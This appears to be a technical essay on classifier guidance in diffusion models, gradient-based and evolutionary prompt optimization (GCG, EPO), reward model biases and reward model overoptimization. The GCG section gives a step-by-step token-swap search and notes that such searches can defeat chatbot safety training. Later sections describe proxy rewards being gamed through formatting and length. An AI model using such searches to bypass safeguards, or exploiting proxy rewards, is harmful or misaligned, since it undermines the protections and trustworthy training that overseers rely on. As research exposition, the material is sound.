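The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier can supply the other. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced classifier guidance, which multiplies the classifier's term by w. The classifier needs training on noisy images because most of the images it classifies are only partly denoised. Activation maximization also follows the classifier's gradient, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the "adversarial gradient".

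Multiplying the gradient of log p(c|x) by w has the same effect as raising p(c|x) to the power w. The combined gradient therefore belongs to the tilted distribution,

q(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^w,

which is also the form that training under a KL penalty leads to.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They suspected that classifier guidance might do well on standard quality measures only because those measures rely on classifiers too, and an attack on one classifier can fool another. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

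∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x).

One network can estimate both terms on the right if its developers blank out the label for a random tenth or fifth of the training examples. At each step, the program runs the network with the label and without it, then follows

∇ log p(x) + w [∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)].

When w is above 1, this goes past the labelled prediction, away from the unlabelled one. A caption can replace the label. The quality measures responded much as they had to classifier guidance, so the earlier gains did not depend on attacking a classifier. Jiang and Ma (2026) describe this method as the default for diffusion models that generate images from labels or captions in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*.

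### Two classes on a line, with the prior kept

In the earlier example of two classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, the score for c had no maximum. The tilted distribution does have a peak, because the prior p(x) falls off on both sides. The two slopes are

d/dx log p(x) = −x + tanh x

d/dx log p(c|x) = 1 − tanh x.

Adding the first to w times the second and setting the sum to zero gives

x = 1 + (w − 1)(1 − tanh x).

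At w = 1 the peak is exactly 1. For w = 10, substituting x = 1.65 into the right-hand side gives 1 + 9 × 0.071 = 1.64, so the peak is close to 1.65. For w = 100, substituting x = 2.45 gives 1 + 99 × 0.0148 = 2.46, so the peak is close to 2.45.

| w | Peak | Average draw | Standard deviation | Probability of c at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 96% |
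| 100 | 2.45 | 2.63 | 0.54 | 99.3% |

The peak moves slowly because the classifier's slope shrinks exponentially once it is confident, while the prior's opposing pull grows with distance. Moving the peak to 10 would take a w of about 2.2 billion. Even at w = 100, about 7% of ordinary members of c lie beyond the peak. Draws from the tilted distribution are therefore still plausible members of c, though they mildly exaggerate what separates c from its rival and resemble one another more than ordinary members do.

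### What happens to images

Dhariwal and Nichol tried w = 1 with a model trained on ImageNet without labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they didn't look like that class to a person. At w = 10 the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images were recognizable, in one example as corgis. By Bayes' rule, w = 1 should already give typical images of the class, so strong guidance partly makes up for errors in the trained networks.

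Beyond that, guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. The table shows results on ImageNet for models that already received the class label. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. The two studies define the scale differently, so the table converts both to w as used here.

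| Study | w | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol | 1 | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| | 2 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| | 11 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Ho and Salimans | 1 | 7.27 | 82 | – | – |
| | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 | – | – |
| | 2 | 7.86 | 298 | – | – |
| | 5 | 21.53 | 421 | – | – |

The Inception Score keeps rising as guidance increases, while the Fréchet distance is best at a small amount of guidance and then gets worse. Ho and Salimans noticed that their images had saturated colours at a guidance strength of w = 4.

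Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) report in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* that text-to-image models generally need larger guidance scales to follow the prompt well. Larger scales also bring garish colours and simpler compositions. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a reward model called ImageReward. The average reward rose from 0.71 at w = 2 to 0.84 at w = 4, then fell to −0.14 at w = 10 and −0.66 at w = 15. The CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, also fell, from 0.318 at w = 4 to 0.290 at w = 15.

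Saturation is still a practical limit in late 2026. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) uses autoguidance, a variant that pushes away from a weaker model's prediction instead of an unlabelled one. Its images became over-saturated once w exceeded about 2.

### Why guided samplers overshoot

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guided samplers don't draw from the tilted distribution, so none of this yet shows what that distribution looks like for images. A correct sampler would add noise to the tilted distribution and follow the gradient of the result at each noise level. Guidance adds noise to the two original distributions and then tilts them. The order matters because noise blurs the classes together and changes the strength of the classifier's gradient.

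In one of their examples, everything follows a normal distribution and the variances can be computed exactly. At w = 10, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.18. A guided sampler that adds noise at each step gives 0.11, and a deterministic one, which adds none, gives 0.002. At w = 1, all three variances are equal.

They also simulated two classes like those in the example above, but further apart, and found that both samplers shifted the results away from the tilted distribution. For the classes at 1 and −1, the deterministic sampler is simple enough to follow by hand. Let m be the fraction of the original signal present in the noisy input, which grows from 0 to 1 as the sampler removes noise. The noisy classes have means m and −m, still with variance 1, and the guided sampler moves x according to

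dx/dm = 1 + (w − 1)(1 − tanh(mx)).

The right-hand side is the same as in the equation for the peak, except that mx replaces x. When m is close to 0, so is tanh(mx), and the sampler moves at nearly the full rate w wherever x is. By the time the classes separate and the push fades, x has gone too far, and it can't come back because dx/dm is never less than 1.

A sampler that starts at x = 0, the middle of the noise, finishes at about 3.55 for w = 10 and 10.2 for w = 100. These are also the median results, since the process keeps the starting points in order. Only about 0.5% of ordinary members of c lie above 3.55, and in practice none reach 10.2. Yet the calculation uses a perfect classifier and prior, and the true tilted distributions peak at 1.65 and 2.45. Strong guidance can therefore produce an absurd result without any error in the learned concept.

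Jiang and Ma derived the exact distribution that deterministic guidance produces. It is the tilted distribution multiplied by

exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g² ‖∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)‖² dt),

where the integral follows the path from the finished image back to noise and g sets how fast noise enters at each point on the path. The extra factor penalizes paths on which the labelled and unlabelled predictions disagree. In the example, they disagree least far out beyond 1, so the factor favours extreme values. Its exponent contains w(w − 1), which grows roughly as the square of w, whereas the exponent of the intended tilt grows only in proportion to w.

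Adding fresh noise reduces the error because it gives the sampler chances to recover. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that, with very small steps, guidance with fresh noise is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step for the class and a small random step that tends towards higher density under a tilted distribution with scale 2w − 1.

### Saturated colours and their repair

Jin and colleagues traced saturation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the length of its latent vectors, the compressed representations from which the model removes noise. Larger values of w gave longer vectors, which decoded to more saturated pictures. They proved that, for a mixture of normal distributions, deterministic guidance pushes samples outward if the class lies on the outer edge of the data, as both classes do when there are only two in one dimension.

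Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, studied the broad areas of colour and brightness in an image. Removing fine detail during sampling left the saturation in place. Removing the broad signal only where it hardly changed from step to step reduced the saturation and kept the picture intact. Their explanation is that small pushes add up when they keep the same direction and tend to cancel when they change direction. If every step brightens a patch slightly, a large w multiplies the total until the patch turns white.

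Sadat and colleagues split each guidance update into parts parallel and perpendicular to the model's current estimate of the finished image. The parallel part only multiplies the estimate by a number greater than 1, like turning up the contrast on a screen. If the parallel part is 5% as long as the estimate, guidance at w = 15 stretches the estimate by 14 × 5%, or 70%. Using only the parallel part added saturation and barely improved the image, while using only the perpendicular part improved the image without the saturation.

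These accounts probably describe much the same process, since stretching an estimate makes it longer and large areas of even colour make up much of its length. Each account led to a correction that leaves w unchanged. Sadat and colleagues shrink the parallel part and limit the size of each update. Song and Lai halve the broad signal in slow-changing areas. The table gives results for ordinary guidance first and then for the corrected version, with saturation on a scale from 0 to 1.

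| Correction | Model | w | Fréchet distance | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat and colleagues | EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| | DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| | Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| Song and Lai | SiT | 3 | 18.29 → 6.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.30 |
| | SiT | 7 | 28.14 → 22.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.43 → 0.37 |
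| | SiT | 10 | 28.64 → 26.82 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.41 |

Shrinking or halving part of the push resembles lowering w, which might explain some of the improvement. A lower w can't explain the results of Jin and colleagues, who rotate the estimate towards the prompt instead of stretching it and limit the rotation to 60 degrees. At w = 10, their method had an average reward of 0.97, compared with −0.14 for ordinary guidance. Ordinary guidance didn't exceed 0.84 at any setting they tried.

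Jiang and Ma instead vary the strength of guidance across steps. Constant guidance gives far more weight to the noisiest steps, so their schedule spreads its effect more evenly and weakens it near the end, where errors in the network's predictions matter most. The schedule reduced saturation at high w in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

The sampler therefore caused much of the distortion, consistent with Jacob Cannell's remark about a badly chosen setting. The corrections don't remove all of it. With Song and Lai's correction, raising w from 3 to 10 in SiT still increased saturation from 0.30 to 0.41 and lowered recall from 0.72 to 0.60. When Song and Lai tested the correction by Sadat and colleagues on Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, it reduced saturation only from 0.39 to 0.36, much less than in the original experiments.

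Even an exact sampler would lose some variety, because the tilted distribution is narrower than the original. It is harder to say how much of the remaining saturation comes from the tilted distribution. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) distinguishes methods that try to sample from the tilted distribution, for instance by adding several small random steps after each denoising step, from methods that only adjust guidance to get better pictures. The corrections in the table only adjust guidance, so they show that better images are possible at high w, but not what an exact sampler would produce.

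### Guiding a model towards something it has never seen

The formula for the tilted distribution may explain why Leo Gao expected it to be so hard to steer a diffusion model towards good faces if its training images contained none. If p(x) is zero for faces, no value of w can produce one. If p(x) is tiny but not zero, a large enough w could in principle produce a face, but increasing w would favour other images first.

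Suppose the model gives faces a density 2^10,000 times lower than that of its usual images, and the classifier gives those usual images a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing a face. Each unit of w then raises the density of faces relative to the usual images by a factor of 2^10, so faces overtake them only when w exceeds 1,000. But suppose the model can also produce a familiar kind of non-face image that the classifier is 90% sure is a face. At w = 1,000, the classifier's doubt lowers this image's density by only 152 bits, whereas a real face starts 10,000 bits behind. The image that fools the classifier therefore has a higher density than a real face until w reaches about 66,000.

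The experiment closest to the one Gao described is in *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024), which trained a diffusion model only on photographs of goldfish and tiger sharks. It then used a classifier that had learned all the ImageNet classes to steer the model towards one of the two fish and, at the same time, towards a class the model had never seen, both with a strength of 10. Every image it shows from this experiment is still a goldfish or a shark, but with borrowed features, such as the oblong shape of a baguette or a background of hay or snow.

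This fits Gao's prediction, but the test was easy to pass. Half of the guidance pushed towards a fish, so fish were to be expected, and a model that has learned only two animals has far fewer features to combine than one that has learned everything except faces. The researchers also wanted fish with unfamiliar features, to stop another classifier from forgetting what it had learned, so they had no reason to look for settings that would produce a good baguette.

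Diffusion models can go beyond their training data by recombining what they have learned. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025), a model learned to draw circles that varied in size, colour and background. Its training data included only four of the eight combinations, but it drew the other four well when prompted for them. However, the training data did include every size, colour and background, and the model had learned what the words for them meant. If the remaining photographs include hands, dolls' eyes and animals, a model might partly assemble a face this way, but the arrangement of a human face would still have to come from the classifier.

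The effect of guidance therefore depends heavily on how much the classifier has learned. CLIP searches produced recognizable pictures of well-known actors without a generative model, so guidance from CLIP could probably make a model trained without faces produce some kind of face. "Impossible" is likely too strong for a score that detailed. Gao's prediction is probably right for an ordinary classifier, because the fish experiment and the arithmetic both suggest that guidance mostly selects and modifies what the prior already contains. Good guided faces are thus weak evidence that the score could identify a good face among unfamiliar kinds of images.

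## Optimized text for classifiers, reward models and language model features

Most of the image searches relied on small steps, because a pixel or a latent vector can change by any amount. Text requires a different search method because a language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". But the fixed vocabulary also lets a program try every possible one-token answer, while trying every possible image is impossible.

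### Using gradients to choose token swaps

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 10^54 ten-token prompts. A model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and a search could adjust these vectors as freely as pixels. But the adjusted vectors seldom match any real token, and replacing each one with the nearest real token can remove much of the activation.

The usual solution is to use the gradient only to suggest token swaps. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the one-hot vector at some position, swapping token i for token j there should change the score by roughly g_j − g_i. A single backward pass gives this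 estimate for every token at every position. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses these estimates as follows.

1. Start with a prompt of fixed length and compute the gradient.
2. For each position, list the few hundred tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one random swap from these lists.
4. Run the model on all of them, keep the prompt with the highest score, and repeat.

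Searches of this kind can also find strings that defeat a chatbot's safety training.

The estimate is crude because it extrapolates linearly from one embedding to another. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested it in *ADAPT* on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the tokens GCG considered, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely than the rest to raise the activation, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Runs from the same starting prompt also reached very different final activations, with a typical gap of a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. A weak result from one run is therefore poor evidence that no stronger prompt exists. The paper's method, which starts from several groups of prompts and combines gradient swaps with words to which the model assigns high probability,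 beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

Early work on optimizing prompts also found clusters of strange tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*). Many of them produced varying answers at a setting where the same prompt should always give the same answer. This is probably because the tokens almost never appeared in the training text, so the models had learned very little about them. A search that can use any token may end up relying on some of these.

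### Activation and fluency

With no other constraint, a search for the highest activation usually produces gibberish. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) added a penalty for improbable text. Their objective for a prompt t is

f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the activation and C(t), the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over the tokens, with p the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Perplexity, e^C, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For twelve-token stretches of ordinary text, C averages 3.7, a perplexity of about 40.

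The best λ varies from feature to feature, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. This produces a curve of the best activation found at each level of fluency.

One test treated Pythia-12B, an open language model, as a classifier whose categories are the possible next tokens. A program searched for prompts that make the model predict "dog" as the next token. The prompts could not contain the word "dog", because without that rule the program often just repeated the target. The score below is the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit among all other tokens.

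| Prompt | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 |
| canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The | 4.62 | 18,840 |

At a score of 3.24, "dog" is about 26 times as probable as the next most likely alternative. The last prompt raises this to about 100 times, but its perplexity is 90 times as high. Most of the improvement came while the text was still partly readable.

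Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". The neuron responded to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to much rarer triggers, such as the misspelling "exmaple". Some prompts combined several triggers, as in "ie example, if", much as an optimized image may contain many dog faces. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to normal, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations below about 5, so the neuron's strongest inputs show only part of what it responds to.

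Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a benchmark, *ContextBench*, with 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. They also built two extensions of EPO. One periodically uses GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts, and the other keeps the most activating tokens and uses a second language model to fill in the rest. The table shows how often each method found a prompt with a higher activation than the best example from a training corpus.

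| Method | Features on which it beat the corpus |
|---|---|
| EPO with refilling | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO with rewriting | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the corpus examples and a description | 17.3% |

The comparison counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Nearly every prompt that Thompson and colleagues published for "dog" would fall below it when measured with Pythia. However, people's fluency ratings closely followed cross-entropy, with a correlation of 0.94.

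Some results corrected mistaken descriptions of features. The corpus examples for one feature were mostly about recent celebrities, but the search found that text about famous people from the past produced higher activations. Another feature responded mainly to the digit "1", which its automatically written description did not mention.

In a second task, the program rewrote a sentence in a story to change the model's prediction for a later word. One story ended with economists calling a politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound", and the goal was to make "rash" more likely. EPO wrote a nonsensical sentence mentioning shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. Any search can exploit an ambiguity like this, because the score measures only the word's probability, not the intended meaning.

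Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency makes the prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches ordinary examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations and did not significantly change the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, and nearly all of those that activated a feature more strongly than any text in the corpus were interpretable. One rater was an author of the study, and all three saw an explanation of each feature and examples from ordinary text, so they knew what to look for.

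This differs from the results for images, where a search without a prior mostly produces static. One reason may be that each token already has a meaning, while a pixel has none. Even a random string consists of pieces of real writing, so the vocabulary works as a weak prior.

The choice between maximizing and sampling matters for text too. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a question q from its answer a. Maximizing P(a|q) gave unreadable strings, some of which made the model much more confident of the answer than the real question did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question given its answer is proportional to P(a|q)P(q), where P(q) is a prior over text. They sampled from this distribution by repeatedly changing, inserting or deleting tokens and accepting each edit with a probability that depends on P(a|q)P(q). The samples were more fluent than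 the prompts from any other method, and the model was only slightly less confident of the answer than with the real questions.

Adding the same prior to GCG did not make its prompts nearly as fluent as the sampler's. However, the sampler began with a plausible question from a model trained to write backwards, while GCG began with random tokens in that comparison, so the better results can't all be due to sampling.

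### Scoring every one-token answer

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers and people's choices between them. Typically, if two answers score r_A and r_B, the model's probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), which depends only on the difference between the scores.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. The table shows some of the results for two reward models from the same developer.

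| | Built on Gemma 2 2B | Built on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom (3.36), LOVE, LIFE, imagination, opportunity |
| Among the lowest | slurs, words for violent crimes, "Hitler" | fragments of computer code, "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

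To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. The reward models scored more than 7,000 of the same items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, which means that they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the visitors, the average was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors were not a representative sample and could see pictures, so some difference between their rankings and the models' is to be expected, but this can't explain why the models' rankings differed from one another.

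Several biases appeared.

- **Identity terms.** The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in the rejected answers that teach models to avoid harmful text.
- **Common words.** More frequent words tended to score higher, even as answers to a question about the *worst* thing ever. For that question, the effect was significant in eight of the ten models after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word is.
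- **Framing.** When the question asked for the best thing, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this was reversed on average, though only half of the models showed the reversal.

An exhaustive search has no starting point, gradient or prior, and it cannot miss the maximum, so the strange rankings can't be artifacts of the search. They must come from what the reward models learned or from the unusual test of answering a large question with one token. The test is a more plausible explanation for the code fragments, which nobody would offer as an answer, than for the low scores of identity terms, because those scores also appeared when the models ranked items from the website.

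The top-ranked answers from the two models in the table pass a version of the test that Nate Soares proposed for faces. "Love" and "freedom" are reasonable answers, and the clearest faults are further down the ranking. But the search covered only 256,000 single-token answers, which is a very small space. If one answer in a million were nonsense that scored above every good answer, a search of this size would have only a 23% chance of finding one, while a complete search of all ten-token answers would find a vast number.

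Christian and colleagues used a modified form of GCG to search for longer answers, and even two or three tokens made a difference. For the Gemma-based model in the table, "LOVE" scored 4.56 by itself and 9.05 between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type. If the difference is read as log-odds, as is usual, the model predicts odds of 89 to 1 that people would prefer the version with asterisks. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", the best longer answer scored 9.68 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The search may have missed higher-scoring answers, including well-written ones, but that would not change the scores of the answers it found.

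### Where the favourite words come from

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Using 54 versions of the question, they compared words about relationships, such as "family", with words about individual achievement, such as "success". When the question was positive, reward models built on Gemma ranked the relationship words higher and the achievement words lower than those built on Llama did. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before training on human preferences.

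To compare two language models directly, the researchers treated the difference in a word's log probability, log q − log p, as a kind of reward, where p and q are the first and second models' probabilities for the word. Ranking words by this difference tended to favour junk that neither model would write. A word that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million scores 9.2, while a word that rises from 10% to 40% scores only 1.4. Likewise, the perfect classifier of two classes on a line scores highest where neither class has any members. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the difference by the average of p and q, which gives 0.00000005 for the first word and 0.35 for the second. With this corrected score and Llama as the second model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

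They also trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Overcoming it seemed to take about 100,000 or more, but two models that other researchers trained by a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000. The highest-scoring word therefore partly reflects the text the underlying model learned from, as well as people's choices.

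*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in how reward models score answers of ordinary length. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six likely biases, including higher scores for redundant detail, polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Three reward models did better on tests for such biases after further training on examples designed to counter them. These were all public models. No major AI lab had released a reward model when Christian and colleagues published the first study in 2025, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

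### Whether unreadable strings carry meaning

An unreadable prompt can sometimes affect a language model in much the same way as a readable one. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) called such pairs evil twins and found that the unreadable prompts often work on models other than the one used to make them. For example, several models are more likely to explain how stars form after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after "What leads to the creation of new stars?" *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared how models process machine-made and human prompts, found differences at every stage, and suggested that models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

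Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* that these strings contain information that models can generally use. The title echoes the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. Duan and colleagues' search shuffled the words of each text, added exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens until two language models could reconstruct the original from the result. One string about starfish kept the numbers and most of the important words, but scattered them among bits of code and unrelated words.

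They then asked ordinary questions about the strings. Some strings described invented things, so models could not answer from memory, and others contained simple maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized string | 80% | 54% |
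| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 instructions and their answers, replacing each instruction with an unreadable version. These models won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions. Part of this success must come from the answers, which remained readable. On a separate set of tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% whether the training instructions were readable or unreadable, and 58.2% after training with no instructions. The instructions mattered more for a larger Llama model, which scored 74.8% with the unreadable versions and 63.1% with none.

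The comparison with non-robust features is weaker than the title suggests. The readable words in these strings point to the right answer, whereas in the experiment with mislabelled photographs only the invisible changes pointed to the right class. Duan and colleagues found that models respond most to words from the original text and little to the rest. They acknowledge that the strings worked much worse when the search could not use the original words. The search adds something, because shuffled text containing the same words gave much lower accuracy, but it may mainly arrange the keywords so that their relationships are easier to recover.

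Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They made 208 ten-token prompts that led Pythia-6.9B to write the same continuation as a natural prompt, then deleted and replaced tokens one at a time. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Such tokens are artifacts of the method, since the search had to produce ten tokens even when fewer would have been enough.

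The last token was almost impossible to replace. It usually led naturally into the continuation, even when the rest of the prompt looked random. For example, a prompt containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ended in "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues." Some of the other tokens were keywords that only a few related words could replace, and others were fillers with hundreds of possible substitutes. The tokens that looked important to the researchers had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. Some of the same changes had similar effects on natural prompts, which suggests that the models don't need a special pathway to process the optimized prompts.

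*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) supports parts of both accounts. The most influential tokens in optimized prompts were mainly nouns and punctuation, as in natural prompts. But the optimized prompts relied on rarer tokens and had distinct internal representations. A model could represent a jumbled string differently from a sentence and still get the meaning of both from the same few words.

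Keywords alone don't convey a text's meaning when it depends on word order. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained language models on English with its syntax systematically scrambled. The models learned these artificial languages when the scrambling preserved the meaning, but learning was harder the more meaning the scrambling lost. For example, if a scrambled sentence reads "The sun revolves around the earth", no model can reliably tell that the original was "The earth revolves around the sun".

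## Penalties for leaving the prior, and how far they protect a wrong objective

Leo Gao compared guidance in diffusion models with the KL penalty that usually keeps a language model near its original distribution when it is trained against a reward model. The two have the same ideal result under one condition.

### What the penalty charges for

The KL divergence of a new distribution q from a prior p is

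D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)].

The divergence of q from p is the average, over q's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under q than under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and infinite if q can produce an output that p cannot. If q keeps only a kind of output that makes up one in 1,000 of p's draws, and changes nothing else, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

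Training with a KL penalty looks for the q that maximizes the average reward minus β D(q‖p), where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log [q\*(x)/p(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p and leaves

β log Z − β D(q‖q\*).

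The first term doesn't depend on q, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = q\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as Bayes' rule, with exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence that updates the prior.

Let the reward be a classifier's log probability, r(x) = log p(c|x). Then exp(r(x)/β) is p(c|x) to the power 1/β, and q\* is the tilted distribution with guidance scale w = 1/β, so halving the penalty β doubles the guidance scale. In the example of two classes on a line, the peak is at 1.65 when β = 0.1 and at 2.45 when β = 0.01. Guided images therefore illustrate what happens when a system optimizes a learned score for value while staying near a prior.

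The comparison is limited because a classifier's log probability can't exceed zero, while a reward model's scores have no such ceiling. If a classifier assigns the target class a probability of 50% for an ordinary image, its score for a fooling image can be at most log 2 higher. At w = 10, that multiplies the fooling image's probability relative to the ordinary image's by at most 1,024. In one reward model, asterisks raised the score of the answer "LOVE" by 4.49, which at β = 0.1 would multiply its relative probability by about 3 × 10^19.

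Training also only approximates q\*, because the network may be unable to represent it and training may stop before reaching it. Guided samplers miss the tilted distribution for different reasons, so the saturated colours they produce may have no counterpart in text.

### Choosing the best of n

A simpler way to optimize a reward, called best-of-n, is to draw n outputs from the prior, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Each draw comes from the prior, so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as it was under the prior.

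Its KL divergence has an exact formula if no two outputs have the same score. Let u be the fraction of the prior's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is the average of log (n u^(n−1)), which comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the highest-reward sample out of n draws gives a KL divergence from the prior of 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching 100 nats would take more than 10^43 draws. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward, can move much further from the prior.

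### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the real objective as a model optimizes a learned one. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a version of GPT-3 against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

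The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the gold score, where a and b are constants for each proxy and method:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were hardly better than chance.

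Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any improvement in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimization taking the answers outside the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

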